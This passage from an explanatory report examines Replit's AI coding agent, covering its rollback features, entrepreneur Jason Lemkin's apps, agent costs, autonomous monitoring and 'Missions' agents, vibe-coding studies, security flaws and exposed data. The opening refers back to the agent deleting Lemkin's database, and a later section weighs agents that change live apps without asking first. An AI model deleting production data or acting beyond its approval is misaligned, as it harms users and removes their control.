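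Recovery has also become more complicated than the "one-click restore for your entire project state" that Masad described. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, which restores only the development database. Users must restore the production database separately, to a time they choose. This separation is sensible because rewinding a live database also erases whatever customers have entered since that time, but a user in Lemkin's position would now have to know about both procedures.

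Lemkin called the first round of changes "mega improvements". By 22 July he was using Replit again, saying he knew it best and the other platforms wouldn't be much better.

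## What have people who do not program built with it since?

The best-documented apps by a non-programmer are Lemkin's. He kept using Replit after the deletion, and in SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, a write-up of an online workshop, he reports having five apps in production. He mentions a breach at the chat company Drift as that week's news, which dates the workshop to about the start of September 2025. He therefore built most or all of the apps before Replit released Agent 3 that month.

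### Lemkin's five apps

One of the apps is SaaStr.ai, a website with business news and an AI chat that has 15,000 to 20,000 users a month. Another grades proposals to speak at SaaStr's events, which attract more than 3,000 proposals a year. A third estimates what a startup is worth, and by Lemkin's count it produced over 250,000 valuations within weeks. He says the apps earn revenue but doesn't give an amount.

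Some of these apps were simpler to build than they look. In an earlier SaaStr post, *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production*, Lemkin explains that he did the hard part of the calculator outside Replit. He used Claude to analyze more than 4,000 venture capital deals, tested the formulas, and reduced the results to three tables. Replit's agent only had to build the pages around the tables, which took a few days. An "AI mentor" for founders took two days, because SaaStr already had a working chatbot from another supplier and only needed a better-looking page for it.

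Lemkin had tested the calculator's formulas beforehand, but the agent's code for applying them contained what he calls a subtle rounding error, which skewed valuations for deals under $5 million by 37%. His basic tests missed the error, and it took three weeks to find, because it appeared only when founders entered certain kinds of deal.

Lemkin advises allowing a month to build a business app with real customers, data and payments, and spending 60% of that time on testing. After launch, he updated SaaStr.ai 22 times in 17 days. All five apps had recurring trouble sending email, and the contact database from July had still not launched.

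Replit Agent can build a first draft of an app in minutes. Lemkin suggests that beginners spend 10 or 15 minutes having the agent build their dream app, then an hour clicking on everything in it. He expects half the buttons not to work and most features to show fake data. Finding and fixing these faults takes up much of the rest of the month.

Lemkin is not a typical user either. He has a small staff, thousands of visitors who can report faults, and a business that can absorb the cost. He recommends vibe coding for founders and product people "with some technical background", which leaves out many of the people Replit wants to reach.

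### Agent 3 and the cost of longer runs

Agent 3 took over part of the testing. According to Replit's *Agent 3 Launch*, the agent opens the app in a real browser, looks for problems, fixes them and tests again. It can work for up to 200 minutes without help, far longer than the first version. It can also build Slack chatbots and scheduled tasks.

Browser tests are better at finding broken buttons than wrong numbers. Lemkin's calculator showed a plausible valuation even when it was off by 37%, and an agent could catch that error only if it had the correct figure from another source. Users therefore still had to check anything that depended on knowledge of their own business.

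They also had to pay for the longer runs. In the forum thread *Today replit charges me $50 every hour*, a user reported spending $50 in less than an hour after Agent 3 launched, when that had normally covered six hours. Another reported spending $300 in three hours. In *Agent 3 is extremely expensive*, a user reported spending more than $300 in a day on three apps. A user in *Thoughts on Agent 3, Replit's Pricing, and Target Audience* paid over $200 in a week for five changes that took about nine hours to get right, and blamed the agents for most of the trouble.

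These complaints don't show the typical cost, because people with ordinary bills rarely start threads about them. But they point to a real problem with charging for the agent's work, since the user also pays for its failed attempts. In *Summary of Replit issues*, a list that forum users compiled, at least six people objected to paying for errors that Replit or its agent had made. At least five thought that features such as the 200-minute runs hid how much they would cost.

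Replit's changelog entry *October 10, 2025* (2025) announced that users could see the cost while the agent was working. This lets them stop an expensive run if they are watching it, but the appeal of a 200-minute run is that they don't have to watch. Replit says it does not refund charges for the agent's work because it has already used the computing power, and it advises users to set a spending limit. One casual user on the forum conceded that the prices might suit a business that would otherwise hire developers. That seems right, but a business can judge the price only if it knows how many attempts a feature will take.

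### From building apps to running them

Agent 4, released in March 2026, can run several agents in parallel, so users can start a new job before the last one finishes. According to TechRadar's *Replit no-code review* (July 2026), the $20-a-month Core plan allows two agents at once and the $100-a-month Pro plan allows ten. Someone still has to try out the changes each agent makes.

The Monitoring Agent, which Replit launched on 22 October 2026, does some of the daily maintenance that Lemkin complained about. Earlier in the year Replit had begun to alert users when a published app went down, but users had to fix it themselves. Cortright's *Replit Monitoring Agent* (2026) explains that the new agent reads the live app's logs and performance figures, looks for the cause of a problem, prepares and checks a fix, and emails a summary. It asks before publishing the fix unless the user has turned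 on automatic publishing.

That choice is hard for someone who can't read code. If the user leaves automatic publishing off, an outage lasts until they approve the fix, but turning it on means the agent can change a live app while they are asleep. Cortright gives no figures for how often the fixes work or make things worse. The system also responds only to faults that set off an alert, and an app that runs smoothly but gives the wrong valuation might never set one off.

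On 17 November 2026 Replit launched Missions, which takes over more of the decisions about what to build. The user sets a goal, a budget and limits, and a group of agents plans, does and tests the work. Replit (2026) gives the example goal "win our first 10 paying enterprise customers". Missions prompts the user to define a customer, for instance whether a paid trial is enough, and the agents then work out which industries and buyers to pursue.

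Replit's main evidence for Missions is DataCat, a system for monitoring its own software. Replit reports that the agents built it in two days within a $3,000 budget, including dashboards, alerts and a way to trace a request through an application. The agents then tested it against performance and reliability targets. If they worked around the clock and used the whole budget, they cost about $62 an hour, a little more than the rate that shocked the user on the forum.

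The monitoring system is a far more advanced piece of engineering than the first version's to-do lists. But this is Replit's account of its own product, and its staff know what a monitoring system should do and can set targets for one. The account is weak evidence of how well someone who has never heard of application tracing would do.

### Which users get good results?

Outside studies suggest that knowing how to program still helps, even when the user never touches the code. For *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025), Geng, Mulla and colleagues watched 19 students use Replit, nine from an introductory programming course and ten from an advanced software engineering course. After half an hour of training, each student had an hour to build a personal budgeting web app while thinking aloud. They could use both Replit Agent and Replit Assistant, a chatbot that proposed smaller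 edits for the user to accept.

The researchers labelled 1,830 actions in the recordings. About 64% were uses of the app itself, nearly all to try out ordinary cases, and 21% were written prompts. Only 7% involved looking at or editing code or logs. Of the prompts, 61% were requests for the AI to fix something. Four students gave up on repairing their first attempt and started the project again.

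Only 26 of the 1,164 actions in the app tested unusual input, such as a negative number or an empty field. Geng and colleagues suggest that many students found so many faults in the basic features that they never got to careful testing. Lemkin likewise found a gap between a demonstration and a product.

The two groups differed most in how they reported faults. On average, 29% of a beginner's prompts gave the AI almost no useful information (for example, "it's still not working"), compared with 8% of an advanced student's. Seven of the ten advanced students referred to particular pieces of code in their prompts, but only one of the nine beginners did.

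These percentages are rough because the study covered only 19 students from one university. The researchers counted what the students did but didn't grade their apps. All the students had studied some programming, so the study doesn't show how a complete novice would do. Presumably, a novice would write even vaguer prompts.

A larger study measured success directly, though not on Replit. For *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026), Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su tested 100 university students in Zurich on a system the researchers had built after examining Replit and three rivals. The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and hid the code from the students. The students had to copy one small app, add features to another, and reproduce a third whose labels gave no clue to its purpose. A grader scored the results without knowing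 whose work they were. The students also took tests of computer science and general reasoning, and wrote an essay explaining a technical idea.

The apps scored an average of 0.45 out of 1. Their scores had a correlation of 0.39 with computer science test scores and 0.29 with essay scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Together, the two skills accounted for about 21% of the differences between students, with computer science contributing roughly twice as much as writing. When the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability, the link with computer science fell to 0.28 but remained statistically significant, while the link with writing fell to 0.19 and was no longer significant.

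Nobody could see the code, so the computer science students could not have gained by reading it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that training in breaking a problem into parts may help people describe what a program should do. Practice with AI did not seem to help, since students who reported more frequent use of language models scored somewhat lower. These are correlations, so they don't prove that taking a programming course would make anyone better at vibe coding. Everyone in the study had already taken a programming course, and nearly four-fifths of the variation remained unexplained.

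Today's models are much better than those in either study, and they may need less precise instructions. Christian Cawley, who reviewed Replit for TechRadar, asked it for a calculator that shows how much Bitcoin a given budget buys in dollars, pounds and euros. Replit made a working app in under three minutes, but that was slower than most of the rival products Cawley tried. Publishing took longer than on any of those rivals, because Replit first ran checks that included a security scan, which users can skip. The free plan's daily allowance of AI credits ran out quickly.

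Cawley's result shows that Replit Agent can build a small app from prompts, as promised in 2024, when someone writes out the requirements clearly. The calculator had no customer accounts or private records to protect.

### Security flaws and exposed data

Lemkin considers security the greatest risk for a business app made this way, and independent tests support him. In December 2025 Tenzai, a security startup, had five coding agents, including Replit's, build the same three apps from identical prompts. Ori David, a researcher at Tenzai, told Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, that the company wanted to find out which tool was best for security. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 apps. Replit's three apps had 13 in total and the other agents' totals ranged from 13 to 16,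 so no agent stood out by this count.

The agents did well against some of the oldest attacks. None of the apps had an exploitable flaw that would let an attacker run database commands through a form or plant code that runs in other visitors' browsers. Standard programming tools have built-in protections against both, and the agents generally used them, according to Tenzai's summary for AppSec Day Israel (2026).

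The agents did worse where the right answer depended on what the app was for. Four of the five let customers order a negative number of items, and three allowed negative prices. All five, including Replit's, built an app that an attacker could use to send requests from its server to any web address. Tenzai was most concerned that the agents almost never tried to add general security controls.

Tenzai sells a product that finds such flaws, so it benefits from bad results. Three apps per agent are also too few to rank the agents. A professional could have asked for the missing protections in the prompt, but someone who doesn't program is unlikely to know what to ask for, so this is a fair test for Replit's intended customers.

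Anyone can see private data in some of these apps without hacking them. In May 2026 the security firm Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify (*AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, 2026). About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. WIRED, as quoted by Slashdot, gave a lower figure, reporting that close to 2,000 of 5,000 public apps appeared to reveal private data. Neither account gives separate numbers for Replit.

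These companies let users host apps on the companies' own web domains. Red Access searched Google and Bing for those domains along with other terms, according to PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*. A search like this finds exposed apps but can't show what share of all apps leak data, since it misses private apps and any that the search engines haven't listed.

The exposed apps also show some of what people were making at work. Axios independently confirmed several, including one that tracked a shipping company's vessels and another with a Brazilian bank's internal finances. Red Access also reported a hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, and a couple's plan for a holiday in Belgium. The reports don't identify which of the four platforms hosted each app. Most are modest internal tools that a company might never have paid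 a developer to build, and some held data the company would not knowingly have made public.

Masad complained that Red Access had given Replit only 24 hours' notice and no list of affected users. He told Axios that users choose whether an app is public or private and can change the setting with one click, so it is "expected behavior" that anyone can open a public app. He has a point, because nobody had broken into Replit. But the safety of a hospital's records then depends on whether an employee understood a setting, and Lemkin had already argued that a product for non-programmers shouldn't rely on that.

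### Strong demand

Replit's revenue has kept growing despite this. It was $2.8 million a year before the agent lifted sales, according to a Business Insider report summarized in Briefly's *Vibe coding startup Replit is projecting $1 billion in revenue*. Revenue passed an annualized $150 million (the latest month's revenue times twelve) in September 2025 and later reached $240 million. The most recent figure, $525 million for April 2026, comes from a weaker source, the company directory Komo. Replit expected to pass $1 billion by the end of 2026.

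Investors put $400 million into Replit in March 2026 at a valuation of $9 billion, three times the previous one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026). Data Phoenix's *Replit launches Agent 4* reports over 50 million users and says that 85% of Fortune 500 companies use the platform. Thorgeirsson and colleagues note Masad's claim that 75% of users never write a line of code.

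These figures show that many people want to make software this way and will pay to try, but not how many finished an app or whether it worked. A company can count as a customer because one team made a prototype. Revenue is an especially poor guide to quality when Replit charges for the agent's work, because a user who pays for five attempts at a feature brings in more money than one whose first attempt works.

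### "Full Self-Driving"

In 2025 Masad borrowed the phrase "Full Self-Driving" for the agent, Tesla's name for a system that steers, brakes and changes lanes but needs a driver ready to take over. The agent now does much more of the work than it did in 2024, including testing, repairs and some of the planning. But most of Replit's users can't take over the programming the way a Tesla driver can take over the driving. When the agent fails, they can only describe the problem again, go back to an earlier checkpoint or pay a programmer.

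Cortright writes that Replit is moving from a single coding agent to "autonomous software teams" that could do anything a modern engineering team can, while the people using them "stay in control".

At a San Francisco conference on 15 October 2026, Masad described a more cautious arrangement for customer support. According to EconoTimes' *Replit Describes AI-Assisted Triage for Customer Support Requests* (2026), agents gather the technical background to each request, and employees choose the reply and decide whether to ask for a code change. A week later, Replit began offering customers an agent that can change a live app without asking them first.
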